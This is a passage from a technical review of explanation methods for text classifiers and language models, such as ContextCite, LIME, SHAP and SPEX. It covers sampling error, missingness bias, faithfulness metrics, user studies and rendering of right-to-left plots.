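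ContextCite can miss duplicates by chance when it uses few masks. If the context contains five copies of the answer, a random mask has a 1 in 32 chance of removing all five. With 32 masks, there is a 36% chance that none removes all five, which leaves the regression with no example of the answer disappearing. With 256 masks, this chance is under 0.1%.

The response itself or the model's training can also supply the information that a removed source contained. Suppose a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The method computes the probability of the second sentence with the first already in place, so the age remains likely even without the source that gives the birth year. Similarly, if the model learned a fact in training, the context gets a low attribution even if it states the answer clearly.

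One of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' randomly chosen examples may show this problem. Llama-3-8B was given a long Wikipedia article about the Australian politician Robert Askin and asked which party he represented. It correctly answered the Liberal Party, but the highest attribution of any sentence was 0.04, compared with a highest attribution of 34.3 in a news summary from the same collection. Either the article indicates his party in many places or the model could answer without it. Removing the whole article would distinguish the two, because the answer would become unlikely only in the first case.

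The evidence on how often duplicates cause trouble is indirect. On HotpotQA, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found a correlation of 0.97 between the effect of removing a paragraph and the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one at a time. If paragraphs often stated the crucial fact twice, removing the whole paragraph would often have a large effect while removing any one sentence would have almost none, and the correlation should be lower. But this comparison can't detect copies in separate paragraphs, which are the more likely kind when a system retrieves several documents. The low linear $R^2$ on HotpotQA doesn't show how common duplicates are either, since sentences that the model needs together also lower it.

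A direct test would start with questions that a single sentence answers, add a paraphrase of that sentence to another document, and compare the attributions before and after. None of the experiments above does this. For a single response, a user can remove all the top-ranked sentences together and check whether the original answer is still likely. If it is, the model has another source for the answer, and repeating the attribution on the shortened context may identify that source.

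## Experiments on repeated runs, rewording and the choice of mask

A linear surrogate can give misleading weights even when the features don't interact. Fitting it to too few masked copies adds random error to the weights. The weights can also accurately measure the model's response to the gaps in the text instead of its response to the lost meaning. These problems need different fixes, so a few checks can help tell them apart.

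| Problem | New random masks | Ten times as many masks | Interaction terms added | Another way of removing words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too few masks | Weights change | Changes shrink by about two thirds | $R^2$ on new masks may fall | Weights change about as much as between runs |
| Missing interactions | Weights stay similar | $R^2$ stays low | $R^2$ rises | Depends on the model |
| Reaction to gaps | Weights stay similar | Weights stay similar | $R^2$ may rise | Weights change |

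The check in the second column requires no more runs of the model. We can split the existing masks in half, fit a surrogate to each half and compare the weights. A reaction to gaps is the easiest problem to miss. A high $R^2$ doesn't rule it out, because a surrogate can predict a model's behaviour on broken text very well.

### Variation between runs

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes an early test that ran LIME 100 times on the same newsgroup post to see how often it selected each word. In a second experiment, with synthetic data and a random forest, LIME did not always select the features that mattered near the data point. In one case, making the neighbourhood ten times smaller recovered them. Drawing more copies from the original neighbourhood would have made LIME's selections more consistent without correcting them.

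Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested the stability of LIME explanations on text classifiers built from DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa. They varied the number of masked copies from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with one from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% for short posts (11 tokens on average), 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms (29 tokens) and 71.5% for IMDb reviews (230 tokens). On the reviews, explanations were especially inconsistent below about 4,000 copies. Burger and colleagues point out that an earlier study used only 500 copies and so overestimated LIME's instability.

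These figures reflect both sample size and variation between runs, since each explanation used its own random copies. They also come from eli5's version of LIME, so the original package might give different numbers.

Similarity is probably lower on long reviews because many of their words have nearly equal weights. Suppose two words have true weights of 0.012 and 0.010, and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. With uniform masks, a run puts the two words in the wrong order about 44% of the time with 500 masks, 31% with 5,000 and 6% with 50,000. If the weights were 0.12 and 0.10, a run with 5,000 masks would almost always order them correctly. Much of the variation in rankings between runs may therefore involve words whose order hardly matters.

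### Rewording the text

Burger and colleagues also tested whether small changes in wording alter an explanation. A search program replaced less important words with near-synonyms and kept the replacements that changed LIME's ranking most. The replacements could not change the classifier's label, and the program could replace at most 10% of the words, or three words in a short text.

In one example, a patient describes a rash and joint pain, and the classifier predicts peptic ulcers. Replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" from third to eleventh place in the explanation but didn't change the prediction.

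The table shows the share of top-ranked words that stayed at the top, averaged over the three classifiers. Burger and colleagues looked at the top five words for reviews, the top three for symptoms and the top two for posts.

| Texts | Same text, new run | Random replacements | Replacements found by the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb reviews | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Symptoms | 83% | 81% | 71% |
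| Short posts | 90% | 75% | 73% |

When LIME runs again on the same review, almost one of the top five words drops out on average. This rerun variation accounts for nearly two thirds of the loss measured after the search for replacement words. On short posts, rewording causes most of the loss, and random replacements cause almost as much as those chosen by the search.

A changed LIME explanation may still be faithful, because the classifier may have relied on different words in the new text even though the label stayed the same. The new texts were also less natural. For reviews, perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, roughly doubled. With short posts, one could eliminate sampling error by running the classifier on every mask before and after rewording, since eleven distinct words have only 2,048 masks. Any remaining change in the weights would then come from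 the classifier.

Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* that the measured instability depends heavily on how two rankings are compared. They repeated the search on DistilBERT with nine similarity measures, using the posts and the symptom descriptions, and counted a success when the similarity fell below a threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the search succeeded on every text with their version of Kendall's tau, which counts the positions where two lists differ. It succeeded on only 7% to 8% of texts with a version of rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list.

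Under the first measure, moving one word from the top to the bottom of a list changes every position, although the other words stay in the same order. Most measures also treat a synonym as a new word. If "puked" replaces "vomit" and takes a similar place in the ranking, the explanation has barely changed, but these measures count one word as removed and another as added. Burger and colleagues therefore propose giving partial credit for synonyms, and they conclude that some earlier claims about instability may be inaccurate.

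### When the model reacts to the gaps

Sampling more masks can't fix an explanation if masking distorts the model's predictions. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give an example from a brain scan in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. A classifier correctly detects a tumour, but blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes its prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

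They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and on masked inputs:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of complete inputs that the model puts in class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked inputs. If masking changes the shares from 50% and 50% to 80% and 20%, the bias is 0.19. If the shares stay the same, it is zero. A shift isn't always an error, though. A spam filter that sees only a few leftover words has little evidence of spam, so it may be right to call more messages harmless.

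Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by adjusting only the model's output. Their method, MCal, multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each, with both fitted so that the adjusted prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the complete one. They tested it on several kinds of data. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B answered medical exam questions with up to 90% of the words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS". The bias varies with the share of missing words, and fitting a separate correction for each share reduced it further. They tested the effect on LIME and SHAP explanations using brain scans, and both improved.

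For a sentiment classifier with a single logit, the simplest version of this correction would change very little. It turns the logit $z$ into $az + b$, which multiplies every weight in a linear surrogate by $a$. If $a$ is positive, the ranking of the weights and $R^2$ stay the same. Both can change if each share of missing words gets its own correction, or if the value function uses probabilities.

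*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and assumes that this removes their meaning without creating unnatural inputs. This assumption is plausible only for models trained with such a token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained only to predict the next token are not trained to treat blank or padding tokens as missing information.

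Llama is a next-token model, so the effect of placeholders on its output may account for some of the variation that Kang and colleagues' linear surrogates did not explain on questions. ContextCite probably has less of this problem because it deletes whole sentences and leaves the rest intact.

Two checks can show whether this matters for a particular text. One is to insert a few placeholders without removing any words. If the output changes noticeably, the model reacts to the placeholders themselves. The other is to add the square of the number of features kept as a term in the linear surrogate. If $R^2$ rises a lot, some of the apparent interactions depend on how much text is missing rather than which words. This second check can't identify the cause with certainty, because $R^2$ would also rise if each additional positive word had less effect on the model's output.

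### Filling the gaps with fluent text

*LIME-LLM* (2026) avoids gaps by having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fill them. For each text, it goes through these steps:

1. Choose 20 masks, giving priority to words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words.
2. For half of the masks, have Claude fill the gaps so that the classifier's label should stay the same.
3. For the other half, have Claude fill the gaps so that the label should change, without using synonyms of the important missing words.
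4. Keep all the unmasked words exactly as they were.
5. Run the classifier on the 20 new texts and fit a weighted linear surrogate.

Keeping the unmasked words fixed improves on LLiMe, an earlier method that paraphrases the whole text. A paraphrase can change the vocabulary, grammar and tone at once, so fitting a surrogate doesn't show which change affected the output.

The test used BERT classifiers and 50 correctly classified texts from each of three datasets: SST-2 (sentiment), HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). The score is the chance that a word marked by people ranks above an unmarked one (0.5 for random ranking). Integrated Gradients, one of the baselines, uses the classifier's internal gradients.

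| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score on every task. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked toxic paraphrases.

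LIME's scores on HateXplain and CoLA are suspicious. If the cause were that deleting words leaves broken text with no useful signal, as proposed, LIME should score about 0.5. Its score of 0.255 on CoLA means that it usually ranked the marked words below the others. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745, the best score on that task. SHAP also removes words, yet it scored above 0.5 on all three tasks.

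A simple error could produce this pattern. By default, the lime package explains class 1. In the usual versions of these datasets, class 1 means "acceptable" in CoLA and "normal" in HateXplain, the opposite of what the classifier predicted for the test texts. In SST-2 it means "positive", which would be right for half of the sentences and would lead to a score near 0.5. This explanation is only a guess from the scores, but it is a good reason not to rely on the reported improvements over LIME of 87% on HateXplain and 135% on CoLA. The comparison with Integrated Gradients is closer and more informative.

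A more basic objection is that the filler has its own meaning. Suppose "terrible" lowers a sentiment score by 2, "great" raises it by 2 and a neutral word has no effect. Replacing "terrible" with a neutral word raises the score by 2, but replacing it with "great" raises it by 4. If the filler is "awful", the score may not change. The attribution depends on the replacement as well as the original word. LIME-LLM strengthens this dependence by telling Claude which label to aim for, so Claude's judgment of what makes a sentence positive or hateful affects the explanation of BERT.

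The choice of filler model did change the results. On SST-2, with the same BERT model and the same sentences, the score was 0.681 with Claude as the filler, 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.578 with GPT-4.1. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes how, with images too, it is hard to separate the effect of the model that fills the gaps from that of the model under study. *Double Trouble* (2021) had already objected to explaining text classifiers with replacements from a masked language model.

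The scores also don't measure faithfulness to BERT. LIME-LLM's developers tuned its prompts partly on important words that Claude had marked, so the method may agree with people because Claude does. A better test would measure how well the surrogate predicts BERT's output on new filled texts, preferably ones filled by a different model.

### Results that depend on how words are removed

The way we remove words also affects tests of explanations. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, remove or replace the rest, and measure how much of the original prediction remains. They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation outperforms, so 50% is no better than chance.

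The random sets leave equally large gaps, so any general effect of broken text should appear on both sides of the comparison. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends a similar control for prompt experiments, because any edit may change a model's output. It compares the effect of a meaningful change with the effect of a change that should not matter.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. They computed attributions from the attention that tokens receive and from the gradient of the output, not with LIME or Banzhaf values. They also compared two ways of removing text, deleting the other tokens and replacing them with passages from other examples after filtering out words that give away the label. The table shows some win rates for attention.

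| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, same task | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IMDb reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Mistral 7B, news topics | 51.7% | 42.7% |

The 44-percentage-point gap in the first row is the largest. Across the three short-text tasks, the median gap for attention was 1.7 points, and deletion gave the higher win rate in two thirds of cases. On IMDb, replacement gave the higher win rate for most models, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves a very odd text. Replacement has the same weakness as LIME-LLM's filler, since the inserted passages may contain sentiment or facts of their own.

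In a small test with GPT-2 on 100 SST-2 sentences, attention had a win rate of 59.8% when the other tokens were deleted, but only 12.9% when they were replaced with an unknown-word token. This supports the concern about using placeholders, such as the unknown-word token, with next-token models.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In some examples, the gradient gave the most weight to an opening "a" and ignored adjectives such as "gorgeous". But nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%. Basu and Chakraborty's published confidence intervals for selected results extend about two to six percentage points on either side, so several of these nine may reflect chance. The claim "worse than random in a third of configurations" is accurate as a count, but there is strong evidence of a misleading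 explanation in fewer cases.

In a separate experiment with BERT, LIME's top tokens preserved the prediction best on SST-2, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.49 for Integrated Gradients, the next best. On IMDb, LIME scored only 0.18, while the plain gradient scored 0.52. Part of the drop may be because the test kept only a fifth of each long review, while LIME's fit gives the most weight to copies with few words removed.

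### Scores that reward keeping more words

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in two published faithfulness scores, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Both treat each word's attribution as a probability. Soft-NS keeps each word with that probability, so a word with an attribution of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the text, and the score is higher if the model's output stays close to the original. Soft-NC removes each word with that probability, and the score is higher if the output changes more.

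A method can raise its Soft-NS score just by giving every word a higher attribution, because more of the text is then kept. Huang and Chan show how much the number of kept words varies on IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Expected number of words kept | Soft-NS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
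| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random attributions | 80 | 0.132 |

Random attributions beat every method here except Grad-ELLM, which is Huang and Chan's own.

Their correction makes all methods keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. It raises every attribution $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Suppose three words have attributions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5, and the target average is 0.3. Raising each attribution to the power of about 2.75 gives 0.75, 0.15 and almost 0, which average 0.3. The words' ranking stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

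With this correction, random attributions had the lowest Soft-NS score on IMDb, and Value Zeroing rose from last place to one of the top two. However, on the corrected Soft-NC, averaged over five datasets, random attributions still beat two or three of the real methods on each of the two main models. Grad-ELLM had the best average, but the same people designed both it and the corrected score.

Huang and Chan didn't test LIME or Banzhaf values. Both can be negative, so testing them would require converting them to numbers between 0 and 1. Without the correction, that conversion alone could determine their scores. The $R^2$ on uniform masks doesn't have this bias, because the masks don't depend on the attributions. Removal tests also avoid it if every method removes the same number of features of similar length.

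## User studies, human annotations and single cases

LIME became known through experiments in which people read its explanations and then chose or repaired a model. These experiments measure how useful an explanation is, which is separate from how faithful it is, because a reader can spot a serious fault in a model even from weights that predict the model's output badly.

### The classifier that read message headers

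Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It labelled 94% of the test posts correctly, but when they explained one of its predictions with LIME, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and are unrelated to religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Deleting the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

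The original classifier got only 57.3% right on a set of web pages collected to test it outside the newsgroup data, with 819 pages for each class. A second version, trained after many of the misleading words had been removed by hand, got 69.0%. On the newsgroup test posts, the original got 94.0% and the cleaned version 88.6%, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

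They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to choose the better of the two classifiers. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, for at most six posts and with at most six words per explanation. The workers were good at finding the better classifier in all four settings, each of which had 100 people. They did better with LIME than with a simpler method that repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction changes. They also did better when an algorithm chose posts whose explanations covered many different important words.

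No group chose without explanations, so the experiment doesn't measure how much explanations help in total. The closest thing to a control is an earlier study that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, in which people read many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and did not notice the problem.

In a second experiment, workers improved the bad classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each read ten explanations of ten words each, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier once for each person. Five new people then repeated the task on each of the ten retrained classifiers, and another five on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers after three rounds. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. When the algorithm chose the posts, people removed about 200 words over each sequence of three rounds, and accuracy on the web pages rose.

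In a third experiment, which used photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

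These tasks suit an explanation with one weight per feature because header words and snow each affect the prediction on their own. The reader only has to notice that they shouldn't matter, so the exact size of the weight is unimportant. In a test without human participants, Ribeiro and colleagues used logistic regressions and decision trees that relied on at most ten words per review, and LIME found over 90% of those words. Decision trees contain interactions, so this finding agrees with Mardaoui and Garreau's result for a small tree.

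Whether readers spot a fault also depends on what they know. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* includes a classifier that separates newsgroup posts on electronics from posts on cryptography. For one post, LIME consistently chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", and the paper treats all three as relevant words that make the classifier look credible. But Netcom was an internet provider and "Sternlight" looks like a surname. The classifier may have been recognising who wrote the post, the fault that LIME had exposed in 2016.

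### Predicting a model from its explanations

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do with a new input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One of their two tests had four steps:

1. Study 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. Predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new examples.
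3. Study the first 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. Predict the output for the new examples again.

In the other test, participants saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the model's output for an edited version. In both tests, Hase and Bansal balanced the examples between correct and incorrect model predictions so that participants could not succeed by guessing the true label.

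For film reviews, accuracy before the explanations was 62.7%, and LIME raised it by 1.0 percentage point. The 95% confidence interval extends about 9.6 points on either side, so the result is consistent with no benefit or with a benefit of ten points. None of the other four methods had a clear effect on reviews either. For census records, where the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points (p = 0.014). That is encouraging, but with ten comparisons of this kind, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 13% of the time.

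Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them with edited inputs. This directly supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about judging explanations by how convincing they seem.

A LIME weight describes a word in one particular text, so it can mislead readers about new reviews. Suppose a classifier scores "bad" at −2, "not bad" at 1, "good" at 2 and "not good" at −2, and scores both "not" alone and an empty text at 0. The Banzhaf value of "not" is 1.5 in "not bad" and −2 in "not good". A person who learns from the first review that "not" is a positive word will misjudge the second.

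In 2018 LIME's inventors proposed Anchor, which explains a prediction with a rule instead of weights. The rule names a few words that, when they are all present, make the model very likely to give the same prediction. For "not bad" it could name both words, so the reader would see that they belong together. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, Anchor raised accuracy on film reviews by 1.7 points, with an interval almost as wide as LIME's. There is therefore no sign that naming combinations helped, but the experiment was too small to exclude a benefit. A rule also does not help with reviews that lack its words. Hase and Bansal point out that an earlier test by Anchor's inventors did not require a prediction for every input, which favours rules that are precise but rarely apply.

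### Guessing and editing deceptive reviews

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people a more active task in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, using classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are only about 60% accurate at telling them apart, while a logistic regression reached 87.8% and BERT 89.8%. Participants therefore had few useful intuitions about what the classifiers were doing.

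For each review, participants first guessed the classifier's output. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence, without changing the experience it described. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but could not invent a complaint about rude staff. The classifier's confidence updated as they typed. In practice reviews, the explanation appeared as highlighted words. A test review without highlights followed every two practice reviews.

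The table gives the results for the logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each word. Its coefficients served as the explanation.

| Measure | No explanation | Coefficients shown in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct guesses | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Average fall in confidence, practice | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| Average fall in confidence, test | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| Predictions reversed, practice | 8.2% | 36.7% |
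| Predictions reversed, test | 15.0% | 16.0% |

The coefficients helped a great deal while participants could see them and a little afterwards. But they hardly improved participants' guesses, which stayed close to chance. A likely reason is that people can't remember and add up dozens of weights. Arora and colleagues cite a study of property valuations in which people could predict a linear model with two features but not one with eight. Missing interactions can't be the reason, because this classifier adds up word scores and the coefficients are exact.

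When participants were tested on BERT, neither LIME nor Integrated Gradients helped them guess its output or edit reviews to lower its confidence. A different linear explanation did help with the editing. Arora and colleagues trained a single linear model to imitate BERT on all the reviews, then showed participants its coefficients and a list of its strongest words. Like LIME, this model has no interactions between words. It probably helped more than LIME because its weights apply to every review, so what people learn from one review carries over to the next.

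All of these studies used classifiers that are now outdated (a support vector machine, small neural networks and BERT). They also mostly asked people to apply an explanation to inputs it was not meant to explain, so a LIME explanation could describe one review perfectly and still fail the test. None of them shows how well people can use attributions to check a long answer from a current language model against its sources.

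### Agreement with human annotations

In HotpotQA, people have already marked sentences, so researchers can compare explanations with people's choices without running a new user study. Kang and colleagues did this for SPEX and two other methods that include interactions, Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap, both with groups of up to three sentences. For each method, they took the ten most important interactions, computed the share of sentences in each that people had marked, and averaged the ten shares. SPEX scored highest at every number of masks tested.

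They did not include LIME or ordinary Banzhaf values, and the score would have been unfair to both. Suppose people marked three sentences. If single sentences count as interactions of order one, a linear explanation can list each marked sentence only once, so even a perfect ranking gets only three full marks out of ten, or 0.3. A method with interactions can also list the three pairs and the triple formed from those sentences, and score about 0.9. The result therefore doesn't show that SPEX finds the marked sentences better than a linear surrogate would.

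It also does not show that SPEX groups the sentences correctly. Sanchez and Yu (2026) object in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* that people marked the supporting facts as a flat set, while SPEX outputs combinations. If people marked both sentences A and B, the list "A, B" and the combination "A with B" both get a full score, whether or not the model's output depended on the combination. The objection carries extra weight because Bin Yu is also one of SPEX's developers.

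In one example with 128 sentences, the three sentences that SPEX ranked as the most important group were exactly the three marked ones, out of more than 340,000 possible groups of three. That would be very unlikely by chance. But it is a single example that Kang and colleagues chose to display, and agreement with the marks is evidence only of plausibility.

Basu and Chakraborty tested whether explanations that agree with people are also more faithful. They used pairs of sentences in which people had highlighted the words that justify the correct label, and measured how much these words overlapped with the ones an explanation ranked highest. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate, their measure of faithfulness, ranged from −0.02 to 0.03 across GPT-2, DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B. Each comparison had 351 to 493 examples, enough to exclude correlations above about 0.14.

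The paper concludes that faithfulness and plausibility are independent, which is too broad a claim to base on one dataset and only attention and gradient attributions. There is also a reason to expect no link for GPT-2. In the paper's tests with different prompts, it labelled only 31% to 34% of such pairs correctly, which is what guessing among three labels would achieve. Words that justify the right answer are unlikely to explain the output of a model that performs at chance. The finding is still a good reason not to use human highlights as a substitute for a test on the model.

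Sanchez and Yu recommend stronger evidence, such as expert reviews in which random interactions are mixed with the real ones, and experiments that intervene on the features an explanation identifies. In a study of inherited heart disease they describe, laboratory work confirmed four of the five genes and gene combinations that an algorithm suggested. For language models, the equivalent is to change the words that an explanation identifies as important and see whether the output changes.

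### The altered trolley problem

Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem with no dilemma. The trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever might strain the reader's muscles. The model had to say whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true or false. The right answer is "true", but the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

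The researchers explained the logit of "true" with SHAP and SPEX. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative values. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". In their interpretation, these words recall the original puzzle, to which the model has learned a standard response.

Butler and colleagues later reported that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms cut the error rate to nearly zero. Someone who had acted on SHAP's ranking would have changed "trolley", seen the error remain and perhaps concluded that the wording was not the cause.

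The two replacements suggest that the words back each other up. If the model made the error only when all four original words were present, replacing "trolley" would have stopped it. It didn't, so "pulling" and "lever" were apparently enough for the model to recall the puzzle without "trolley". A negative four-word interaction, however, would more naturally suggest that all four are needed. The mismatch may arise because masking "trolley" removes its meaning, while replacing it with "tram" keeps it. For the same reason, SHAP's values could be accurate about masking even though they were misleading about synonyms.

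Butler and colleagues report no results for replacing only "pulling" and "lever", so we can't tell whether "trolley" mattered at all. They also report none for replacing four other words, so we can't rule out that almost any rewording would have broken the resemblance to the famous puzzle.

The test didn't include LIME or Banzhaf values, which might have ranked the words differently from SHAP. They would share its main limitation, though, because a list of single weights can't show that four words have to change together. A reader who sees several words with similar negative weights should therefore try replacing them together as well as one at a time. The case shows that the problem can occur in a commercial language model, but one puzzle, chosen because the model fails on it, can't show how often it occurs.

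### Plots in right-to-left languages

Some readers can't use an explanation because they can't read the words in it. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, examined SHAP and LIME plots for Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which are written from right to left. The attributions were correct, but Matplotlib, the Python library that draws the plots, placed the letters in the wrong order. In the three languages that use Arabic script, it also failed to join letters that should be connected.

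To measure the damage, Zia and Malik drew 200 words per language as plot labels and used a text-recognition program to extract them. The character error rate is the number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or changed to recover the original word, divided by the word's length. It is 0 when the word is recovered perfectly and near 1 when almost none of it is. They tested Matplotlib's default output and a common workaround, in which the programmer reshapes and reorders the letters before plotting.

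| Language | Default, version 3.10.8 | Workaround, version 3.10.8 | Default, version 3.11.0 | Workaround, version 3.11.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Persian | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Hebrew | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Urdu | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, largely fixes the default plots. Most of the remaining errors for Hebrew and Urdu come from the recognition program, since it made about as many on correctly drawn text. But the new version breaks the workaround without giving a warning, because it reorders letters that the programmer has already reordered. Anyone who upgrades should remove the workaround from their code. For Urdu, they also need to supply a Nastaliq font, which Matplotlib doesn't choose by itself.

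Zia and Malik offer their own package, which had the same error rates under both versions. Its plot layout still runs from left to right, and Zia and Malik have not yet tested the package with native readers.
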